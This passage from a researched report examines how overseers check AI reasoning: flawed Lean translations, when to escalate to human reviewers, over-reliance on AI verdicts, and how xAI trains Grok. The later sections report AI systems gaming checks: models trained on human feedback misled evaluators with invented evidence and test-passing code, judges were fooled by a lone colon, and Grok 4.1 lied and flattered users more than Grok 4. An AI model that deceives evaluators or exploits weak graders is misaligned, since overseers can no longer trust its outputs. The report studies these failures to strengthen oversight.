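Dafny and Lean check a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that it expresses what its author meant. This is the main weakness of every method in this section. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates it with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. A faithful translation states that there is some point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. If the translator swaps the order of "there is some point" and "for every point", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, but a proof of the swapped version would not show that the function reaches a maximum.

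In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how often Lean accepts a translation that means something different from the original statement. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well-formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning.

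GPT-5.2 produced more good translations when it could read Lean's error messages, but the judges also rejected a larger share of the translations that Lean accepted. When the model worked without tools, Lean accepted 54 translations and the judges rejected 9 of them (17%), leaving 45 good ones. When it could read the error messages, Lean accepted 203 and the judges rejected 76 (37%), leaving 127. A model that keeps changing a statement until the errors disappear may end up with one with a different meaning.

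Some of the mistakes are subtle. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. This assumes that the matrices have inverses. Lean's library uses the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but lacks the identity. One of the three human reviewers still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

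Newer models seem to do much better. Lean accepted 94% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although neither model had tools. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of them, but a closer review by two other AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, found only 4 real errors among these. The true error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may also have seen the textbooks in training.

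As translators improve, a larger share of an AI judge's rejections are false alarms. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the translations are bad.

### Translators that repair mistakes

Textbook statements are nearly always true, but an overseer also needs a translator that preserves the errors in false ones. In *FaithformBench* (2026), Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues tested this with 12,784 correct reasoning steps. They had a model alter each step slightly to make it wrong, translated both versions into Lean, and tried to prove each translation and its negation. If the translation of a wrong step could be proved, the translator had silently corrected the mistake.

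All four models built specially for translation often corrected wrong steps as they translated them. Goedel, which translated correct steps best, was also the most likely to correct wrong ones, probably because its training had rewarded statements that Lean could prove. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this much less.

In one example, where 3^x = 5, the altered step gave 51 instead of the correct 45. The translator declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from a condition that can never hold, so the false step became provable. When translating the original step, the same translator had correctly allowed x to be any real number.

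The same pattern appears in students' work. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean and then describes the Lean version in plain language. The system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). An overseer who knew only the first figure would greatly overestimate how reliably the system translates incorrect steps.

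The plain-language description gives people who can't read Lean a way to notice such mistakes. In one study, 23 students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. They mostly overlooked an unfaithful translation when the system had marked the step as verified, because they looked first at the steps with error messages. Reading the Lean code itself helped only three students, one of whom discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero.

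The students were checking their own proofs, so they knew what they had meant. An overseer who reads Grok's reasoning doesn't have this advantage and may do worse. Some simple precautions can help:

- A model that has not seen the original step describes the formal version in plain language, and the overseer compares the two.
- A solver looks for a case in which the conditions of the statement hold. If there is none, as with 3^x = 5 and whole numbers, the proof is worthless.
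- The overseer changes a number to make the step wrong and translates it again. If the tool can still prove it, the translator is repairing mistakes.

A translation that took many steps may also be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that, among runs with access to Lean's error messages, 83% of those that took one or two steps produced a translation that passed the judges, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. A person with little time should therefore check the translations that took the most steps first.

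### What people still do with a checked proof

Readers can misunderstand what a correct proof establishes. One of the 37 Dafny proofs concerns Quickhull, an algorithm that finds the smallest convex shape around a set of points. Wesselink and colleagues proved it correct only for points in "general position", which rules out special arrangements such as three points on one line in two dimensions. If Grok reported that the proof covers any set of points, that claim would be false even though the proof is correct.

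Somebody also has to know the earlier work behind a proof. The proof about networks that lose two points uses a version of the algorithm that other researchers had corrected after its publication. The proof about matching points drew on a detailed verification that Abdulaziz and colleagues had done in Isabelle. Wesselink and colleagues credit both sources, but Dafny would have accepted the files without those credits, because a proof checker cannot detect missing credit.

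## Deciding when a person must judge and what to show them

No tool can settle whether a bus will last 12 years, as step 11 of the bus answer assumes. A search can show how long other cities kept their buses, but not how long this city will keep one it hasn't bought yet. For such cases, xAI proposed in 2023 that the AI ask for human feedback "when necessary". Comparing the downsides of asking with those of not asking gives a rule for when feedback is necessary.

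### A rule for escalation

Let p be the chance that a step is wrong and L the loss from accepting it if it is. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c, and the reviewer notices an error with probability h, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − h) × L. The review is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs:

p × h × L > c

Suppose that accepting an error costs 500 dollars and a review costs 10. If the reviewer notices every error, a review is worthwhile when p, the probability that the step is wrong, is above 2%. If the reviewer notices only half of them, p has to be above 4%. A less reliable reviewer should therefore check fewer steps. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), a job listing for humanities specialists, offers 35 to 75 dollars an hour in the United States, so 10 dollars buys between 8 and 17 minutes of a tutor's time.

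The rule also determines how many reviewers to ask. If p is 10% and each reviewer independently notices half of the errors, the first saves 25 dollars on average, the second 12.50 and the third 6.25. At 10 dollars per review, only the first two are worth asking.

Reviewers also reject some correct steps, which the simple rule does not account for. If a reviewer rejects a correct step with probability f, and each such rejection costs F, the saving shrinks by (1 − p) × f × F. For a step with a 5% chance of being wrong and a reviewer who notices half of all errors, the review saves $12.50, which is enough to justify it. But if the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct steps and each rejection causes $50 of needless work, the saving drops to $7.75 and the review is no longer worthwhile.

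L is fairly easy to estimate for a purchase but harder for a verdict used to train Grok, because the harm depends on how many tutors make the same mistake.

### Estimating the chance of error

A checker has to estimate p for each step from signs of trouble. One sign is low confidence, which a model can state as a percentage. That percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the steps the model rates 90% certain are right.

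In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead measured a fact-checking model's confidence by repetition. The model judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers 50 times, and they took its confidence to be the share of correctly formatted runs that agreed with the majority. Trained raters had already labelled every sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

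This measure tracked accuracy fairly well. The model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. Even so, these figures imply that about 125 of its 236 mistakes were among the other 1,638 sentences. Repetition can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, for example because it always misreads the same page.

Disagreement between checkers is another sign that a person may need to judge. It is more informative if no checker sees the others' verdicts first and if the checkers are different models, since copies of one model tend to share its errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss questions on which they disagreed. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared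 with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time. An overseer who saw only the final verdicts would often miss the useful warning that the copies had first disagreed. Disagreement can also be a false warning, for instance when two checkers read an ambiguous claim differently and each is right about its own reading.

The third sign is a failed tool. The search may find nothing, the script may crash, or a translation into Lean may need twenty attempts. Such a failure does not show that the step is wrong, but the unchecked step is at least as likely to be wrong as it was before, and often more likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 factual claims, 22% of those that the search left unsettled were false, far above either threshold. A tool that runs without trouble can also mislead, as the tests that expected 5,280 litres of diesel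 did.

Because every sign can miss errors, people should also review a random sample of the steps that looked safe. Otherwise, nobody would find out if the estimates of p were too low. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 150 random steps, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, reaching the same confidence takes about 300 steps. In Jain and colleagues' data, the model misjudged about 7.6% of the sentences above the confidence threshold, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have included at least one mistake.

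### The life of the bus

If the bus lasts 14 years instead of 12, the electric bus's savings are worth 105,631 today, which is 5,631 more than its extra price. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the bus will last 14 years, and that the city's fleet manager would notice the mistake 80% of the time. Asking the manager then saves 1,351 per bus on average (0.3 × 0.8 × 5,631). Half an hour of the manager's time costs far less than that, so the overseer sends the step to the manager.

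The loss from an error can depend on other steps. A discount rate of 3% instead of 4% would not reverse the answer by itself, and neither would a life of 13 years, but together they make the savings worth 106,350, which does reverse it. An overseer who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither needed review, so it is worth also recalculating with pairs of plausible errors.

The calculation also makes the manager's task easier. The answer changes at just over 13 years, so the manager only has to judge whether the city would run the bus for longer than that. It also helps to ask the manager an open question about what usually ends a bus's life, because the reply might bring up something the 12 steps leave out, such as replacing the battery.

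The overseer could show the manager Grok's estimate that a bus will last 12 years, Grok's reasons for it, the service records of earlier buses, or the strongest arguments for a short life and for a long one. Experiments suggest that this choice affects how many errors people notice.

### Verdicts, explanations, evidence and arguments

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed people a model's critiques of the answers they were rating. With the critiques, people found more flaws of every severity, though mostly minor ones, gave the answers lower ratings, and took slightly longer. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that people accepted them without much thought.

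In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. When a model's explanation was wrong, the crowdworkers relied on it too much. The researchers concluded that models' explanations may be no substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences.

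Jain and colleagues divided the parts of AI help more finely. They split paid online raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different amount of the fact-checking model's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
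|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did considerably worse than they did without help. In the escalation rule, h was 64% with quotations alone and about 45% with all three. With L at 500 and c at 10, the threshold for a review therefore rises from 3.1% to 4.4%.

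Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference (68.7%). Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the AI picking out the relevant passages. This makes it more important to guard against the one-sided selection of sources that the WebGPT researchers warned about.

People use evidence more when they don't have to leave the page to read it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents they could open with a click. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies the paper cites, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources.

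The AI was wrong about half of the claims, and participants could either use its verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Adding an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference. But 55% to 57% of the people who got an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't get one. Since every group had access to the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

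Warren and colleagues removed source names to avoid bias, but participants tried to guess the sources, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. In real oversight, it would be better to show who published a document and when.

Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. In one of Jain and colleagues' ten groups, raters saw two AI reports, one for each verdict. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group, although the difference from unaided raters could be due to chance. These raters had a lot of text to read, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

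Carro and colleagues used shorter arguments and asked about little-known scientific and technical developments, on which few people have any expertise. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers in three turns of about 100 words each. By design, roughly half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, where one copy argued for a single answer, right or wrong, and responded to questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

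This is evidence for hearing both sides, but weaker evidence than a gain of 16 percentage points suggests. Guessing gives 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would probably improve somewhat just by guessing again. The percentages imply that the groups had about 90 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between the final scores of groups that size.

Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier trials, in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. A tutor who checks a factual claim can usually open the same pages as Grok, so showing the tutor quotations seems the better default. Arguments on both sides may be more useful for a judgement like the life of the bus, which the sources don't settle.

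A weaker AI judge would be cheaper than a person, but less predictable. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance.

### When people improve on the AI and when they make it worse

A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues' own data include cases where the pair did worse than its better member and cases where it did better than either alone.

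People and the AI together did better when each judged the sentences they were better at. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of unaided people judged 80.6% correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and the AI judged the rest, and to 91.3% when those people could also see the AI's search results and quotations. This worked because the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy, and because people and the AI found different sentences difficult.

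The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. Many of the people who got the quotations had also taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the last two points. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the total would have reached only about 93.5%, because nobody would have checked the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

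On the 1,638 sentences where the AI was more confident, it was right about 92% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right about 82% of the time. The simple escalation rule would send these sentences to people, since the AI's 7.6% error rate is above both thresholds, but replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs would have added far more errors than it removed. The rule should therefore account for the harm done by wrongly rejecting correct steps. A reviewer who looks at a confident verdict, for example in a random sample, should overturn it only for a specific reason, such as a quotation that contradicts it.

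CriticGPT's teams with human reviewers were an intermediate case, with fewer invented bugs than the critic alone but no clear gain in real ones.

### Over-reliance, fatigue and lack of expertise

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's verdict when one's own judgement or the evidence would have shown it to be wrong. Warnings alone do not seem to prevent it. Jain and colleagues warned raters in the tutorial, and again beside the assistant's output, that the assistant made mistakes, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still followed them too often.

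Paying raters for accuracy did not help much either. In another round, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But even with a bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters. They may have been trying hard and still found the AI convincing.

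Showing only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, did work. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. An overseer can combine the two by having the reviewer read the evidence and record a verdict before seeing the AI's. If the verdicts differ, the reviewer looks again or passes the step to someone else. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for steps where an error would be serious.

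The best kind of help also changes as reviewers improve. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a third round, unaided individuals' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than giving them no help. A company that tests its reviewing software once and never changes it could therefore make its experienced reviewers less accurate.

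Fatigue has been studied less, and none of these trials compared fresh reviewers with tired ones. Carro and colleagues did limit the length of the arguments because they worried about attention, and Jain and colleagues suspected that some raters had ignored the long two-sided reports. Fatigue matters when setting the threshold for escalation. If a reviewer notices 80% of errors when checking 100 steps a day but only 40% when checking 200, the reviewer catches no more errors with the longer list, even if the added steps are just as likely to be wrong. They are usually less likely to be wrong, because a sensible overseer escalates the most doubtful steps first, so the reviewer catches fewer errors in total. It is therefore better to raise the threshold on a busy day than to send everything.

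A reviewer who lacks expertise may notice few errors even when fresh. Suppose a generalist charges 10 dollars to review a medical answer and notices 30% of the errors, while a doctor charges 25 dollars and notices 80%. If L is 500 dollars, both reviews become worthwhile when p is between 6% and 7%. But when p is 20%, the generalist's review saves 20 dollars after the fee and the doctor's saves 55.

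If no expert is available, several non-experts can partly substitute for one. In Carro and colleagues' trial, groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards. Collecting people's verdicts separately is cheaper and apparently no less accurate.

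Reviewers' confidence can show which verdicts need a second opinion. Across Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of the judgements that people made after reading a debate were right. Only 27.6% of the judgements were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75.0% of those were right. Since a quarter of the confident judgements were still wrong, reviewers' confidence would help decide when to find an expert on a medical or financial claim, but it would not replace the expert.

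### xAI's tutors

At xAI, AI tutors would receive the escalated steps. Their work used to include a good deal of general labelling. Engadget described the annotation team's job in 2025 as categorising raw data and putting it in context so that Grok could learn from it.

On the evening of 12 September 2025, xAI emailed the generalists it was laying off to tell them that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). They lost access to company systems at once, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. The next day, xAI announced on X that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance, medicine and safety. Whether it reached that target is not public.

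Its job listings since then describe work that tools can't easily do. In *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), a January listing, xAI sought people to find hidden assumptions, statistical fallacies and rhetorical tricks in Grok's output, and to write prompts that would expose further weaknesses. Applicants needed published analytical work and a strong record in forecasting or something comparable, such as publicly correcting their own errors. The pay was $50 to $70 an hour.

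In the humanities listing from September 2026, the tutor's job is to flag confident-sounding errors, misused sources and claims that go beyond the evidence. The job also includes writing model answers, using primary sources where these exist, and helping engineers design tests and marking criteria. xAI's *AI Tutor* listing for software engineers, since closed, offered 40 to 100 dollars an hour for evaluating and correcting AI-written code, and required experience with testing tools.

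The shift to specialists has not been smooth. In early June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had stopped hiring them after months of recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting, added that the pause was probably temporary and that human resources was overwhelmed. Days later, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported a new listing for Chinese tutors, so either the pause had exceptions or it was already ending.

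The team also got a new head that month. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, had replaced Diego Pasini, and that the team included hundreds of experts. By July xAI was looking for someone to train new tutors so that the team could "scale rapidly", according to its *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026). This and the September listing suggest that hiring had resumed, at least in some fields.

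Bloomberg Law noted that xAI's rivals rely more on contractors from outside firms. Direct hiring could make it easier to keep experienced reviewers and to learn how many errors each one notices. But xAI also offers tutor jobs to contractors who set their own hours and whose projects typically take at least ten hours a week. If practice matters as much as it did in Jain and colleagues' trials, tutors who work occasionally may improve more slowly.

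Two job listings from August 2026 come closest to the 2023 proposal. xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026) includes improving tutors' workflows with AI agents "where helpful" and using agents to measure how much the resulting data improves Grok. xAI's *Human Data* (2026), for an engineering role, includes designing the interfaces tutors use to label Grok's output. Both mention procedures for validating factual accuracy. The listings describe work xAI wanted done, so they don't show that a system for assisting tutors was already in use.

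xAI has not published a rule for deciding which outputs go to tutors, or said whether tutors also check a random sample of the rest. It is also not public whether tutors see an AI's verdict before they record their own.

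## Turning the checks into training feedback

When an overseer checks the bus answer, one transport department benefits. If the developer also uses the result in training, it can change how Grok answers many later questions. Most checks used this way have to be automatic. Suppose Grok attempts 500,000 tasks 16 times each during training, for a total of 8 million attempts. SAFE's fact checks cost 19 cents per answer, so grading every attempt at that rate would cost about $1.5 million. Human review at $10 per attempt would cost $80 million.

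### Four ways to use a check

The simplest way is to filter examples. A model writes many solutions, a checker discards the faulty ones, and supervised fine-tuning trains the next model to imitate the rest. If Grok wrote 50 versions of the bus script, the developer might keep only those whose diesel figure fits the city's fuel accounts.

Filtering works badly on tasks that the model rarely gets right. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 solutions are correct, it keeps 500 correct and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the kept examples are wrong. If only 2% are correct, it keeps 20 correct and 49 wrong ones, so 71% are wrong.

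In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead score the final result, for example with 1 if it matches a known answer and 0 if it doesn't. This outcome reward is easy to compute and leaves the model free to find its own method, but it can also reward bad work. When the bus script reported gallons as litres, the diesel bus still correctly came out cheaper. A score based only on the choice of bus would give that attempt full marks, and training on that score would make the unit mistake more likely.

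A step reward would mark the diesel figure as wrong and still give credit for the sound steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of reward in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one reward model on human labels for about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition problems, and another only on whether the final answers were right. Each then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome-trained model for 72.4%, compared with 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The researchers did not train the solver with these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable step scores remain when a solver is trained on them.

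The developer also has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were right. If each step has a 98% probability of being right, a 12-step answer scores 78% and a 24-step answer scores 62%, so a model could raise its score by leaving steps out. If the developer added the scores instead, the model could raise its score by adding trivial steps. Using the lowest step score avoids both problems, but an answer with ten bad steps can then score the same as an answer with one.

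The fourth way is to let the reward model call tools before it gives a score. This is closest to what xAI proposed in 2023, except that a model replaces the tutor.

### Reward models that call tools

If an answer contains a fuel price, an ordinary reward model can only compare that price with what it learned in training. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), Li, Chai and colleagues presented Themis, a reward model that first writes down what it needs to find out. It then calls a tool, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine, reads the result, explains its judgement and gives a score.

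The researchers trained Themis on about 15,000 examples that used seven tools. Across eight tasks, it ranked answers 17.7% better on average than ordinary reward models. They chose tasks that had a suitable tool, including arithmetic and calendar questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical mix of requests.

Later systems are more selective about when to use a tool. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary reward model for general quality and adds two kinds of checks. One looks for factual errors, and the other writes and runs short programs to test whether the answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A separate component decides which checks an answer needs, so the system doesn't search the web when the user asks for a poem.

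In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a judge when to run code. It beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. With only 8 billion parameters, it ranked longer lists of answers about as well as Claude Opus 4.

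Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search and code execution in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* and tested them on long factual answers, mathematics and code. The tools improved the judges' verdicts in many cases but not all, and seemingly minor choices, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, noticeably affected the results.

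Tools also make scoring slower and less predictable. A search engine may return different pages for two attempts at the same task, so identical answers can get different scores. Checks can also hang. If 1% do, a batch of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly contain at least one that hangs, and the developer must either wait or proceed without the result. Counting a timed-out check as a pass would make training favour scripts that never finish, while counting it as a failure would penalise slow but correct programs, so it is usually better to leave the attempt out.

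### What xAI has disclosed about Grok's rewards

Models have graded Grok's output in training since at least 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists three sources of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders. Verifiable rewards usually come from a program that runs tests or compares the output with a known answer.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement published on the same day, has a little more on the graders. xAI used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to evaluate responses at scale and without people. "Agentic" suggests that the graders could take several actions before scoring, perhaps including tool calls, but xAI did not specify this. It also didn't say whether the graders were versions of Grok.

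xAI developed this method to improve Grok's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which it called "non-verifiable" signals. In the 2023 proposal, tools would check what they could and a person would judge the rest when necessary. For Grok 4.1, models took over some of the judging that tools can't do. That may well have been necessary at this scale, but it makes the graders' own tastes and blind spots more important.

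According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company also uses a language model to judge how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward for attempts that show it. xAI applies this penalty in tasks designed to provoke the behaviour, or more generally across several kinds of task.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 refer only to "human and synthetic reward signals". This is vaguer than the wording for Grok 4.1, because "synthetic" could cover both a test suite and a model's opinion, which fail in very different ways.

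According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 models wrote example solutions for training Grok 4.6 in science, software engineering and office work, at several levels of reasoning effort, and model-based checks screened out "problematic" ones. The company didn't define "problematic" or publish how many examples the checks removed. If the checkers were also Grok models, mistakes that Grok 4.5 makes consistently could easily have reached Grok 4.6.

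The human contribution is partly synthetic. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, states that employees and tutors create training data where suitable material doesn't exist. Tutors also used the company's own models to generate text and audio conversations. A conversation that a tutor produced with Grok is less independent of Grok than the tutor's own writing.

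Outside researchers have rated xAI's disclosure very low. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* counted among the lowest in the index's history. IBM scored 95, and the average was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition.

The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives xAI no points for disclosing who produces its human-made data, what instructions they receive, where its synthetic data comes from, or what each stage of training is meant to achieve. The index team compiled this report itself, whereas seven other companies submitted their own, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The report also covers Grok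 3, and later model cards name the stages of training and some sources of synthetic data, so xAI might score slightly better on those points now.

The report also quotes xAI's launch statement for Grok 3, in which xAI said it was "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight" and in adversarial robustness during training. So the aim from 2023 was still on its agenda in early 2025.

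Three facts that are not public would help outsiders judge how well Grok's training signals work: which tools the graders can call, how often they pass wrong answers and reject right ones (preferably for each kind of task), and how much of the reward comes from people. The tools matter because a grader that opens the cited page can catch a false citation that a grader relying on memory would probably miss.

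### Why a check weakens when a model trains against it

A checker that passes only 5% of wrong answers may seem fairly safe. But in reinforcement learning, the model often attempts the same task many times. If it produces 20 different wrong answers and the checker's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

In practice, the answers will resemble one another, so the chance will usually be lower. If the checker always gives the same verdict on all 20, the chance stays at 5%. But once a wrong answer has passed, training makes similar answers more likely, and they will probably pass too.

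The size of this effect can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose the developer adds the term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The best possible result of training then gives each output y a probability proportional to

old probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the score, and β sets how strongly the term holds the model back. Let the score be 1 if the checker passes the output and 0 if it doesn't, and let β be 0.2. Training then makes every passing output exp(5), or about 148, times as likely relative to the failing ones. For the hard tasks on which the model was right 2% of the time, this gives:

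| Output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 2% | 27% |
| Wrong, passes | 4.9% | 65% |
| Wrong, fails | 93.1% | 8% |

Training has raised the share of the model's answers that are correct from 2% to 27%, but the checker passes 92% of them, so a developer who trusted that figure would believe the tasks were nearly solved. The checker hasn't changed, but it now passes 89% of the model's wrong answers instead of 5%, because training has removed most of the wrong answers it could detect. An error rate measured on the untrained model's answers can therefore be badly out of date by the end of training.

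In this example, more training never makes the model worse, because correct answers always pass. With a less reliable score, it can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small model, the large model's score followed roughly

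d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the picked answers are from the model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. This score rises until d reaches a / 2b and then falls, while the small model's score goes on rising. At d = a / b, the whole gain is gone. A developer who can see only the small model's score won't notice the turning point.

### Passing without being right

Human judgement can also be the weak check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human preferences and then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the models more convincing without making them more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems.

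No one had told the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, they learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. The time limit made the evaluators' task harder than careful review would be, but a busy tutor may not have much more time.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in two kinds of automatic checker in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. Programs that used fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with the known one often rejected correct answers written in an unusual format. Models used as checkers made fewer such mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but they were easier to exploit during training, when the model being trained discovered patterns that they wrongly accepted. The checker that is more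 accurate on a fixed test could therefore be the worse one for training.

Some of these patterns contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges often accepted responses that consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:", which a person would reject immediately. A checker that is very good at catching subtle errors can therefore still accept an absurd response, and testing it only on ordinary wrong answers won't reveal this.

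Grok 4.1's results may reflect the same kind of problem. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred it to the previous production model 64.78% of the time. But some of its results for honesty and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, were worse than Grok 4's:

| Model | Gave in to a user's wrong suggestion | Lied under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 7% | 43% |
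| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 19% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 23% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 4% | 27% |

xAI reported that training Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic had reduced both problems. This may be true relative to the same model without that training, for which the card gives no figures. One possible explanation for the rise since Grok 4 is that the new graders rewarded agreeable answers. The published results can't confirm this, because xAI changed more than the graders.

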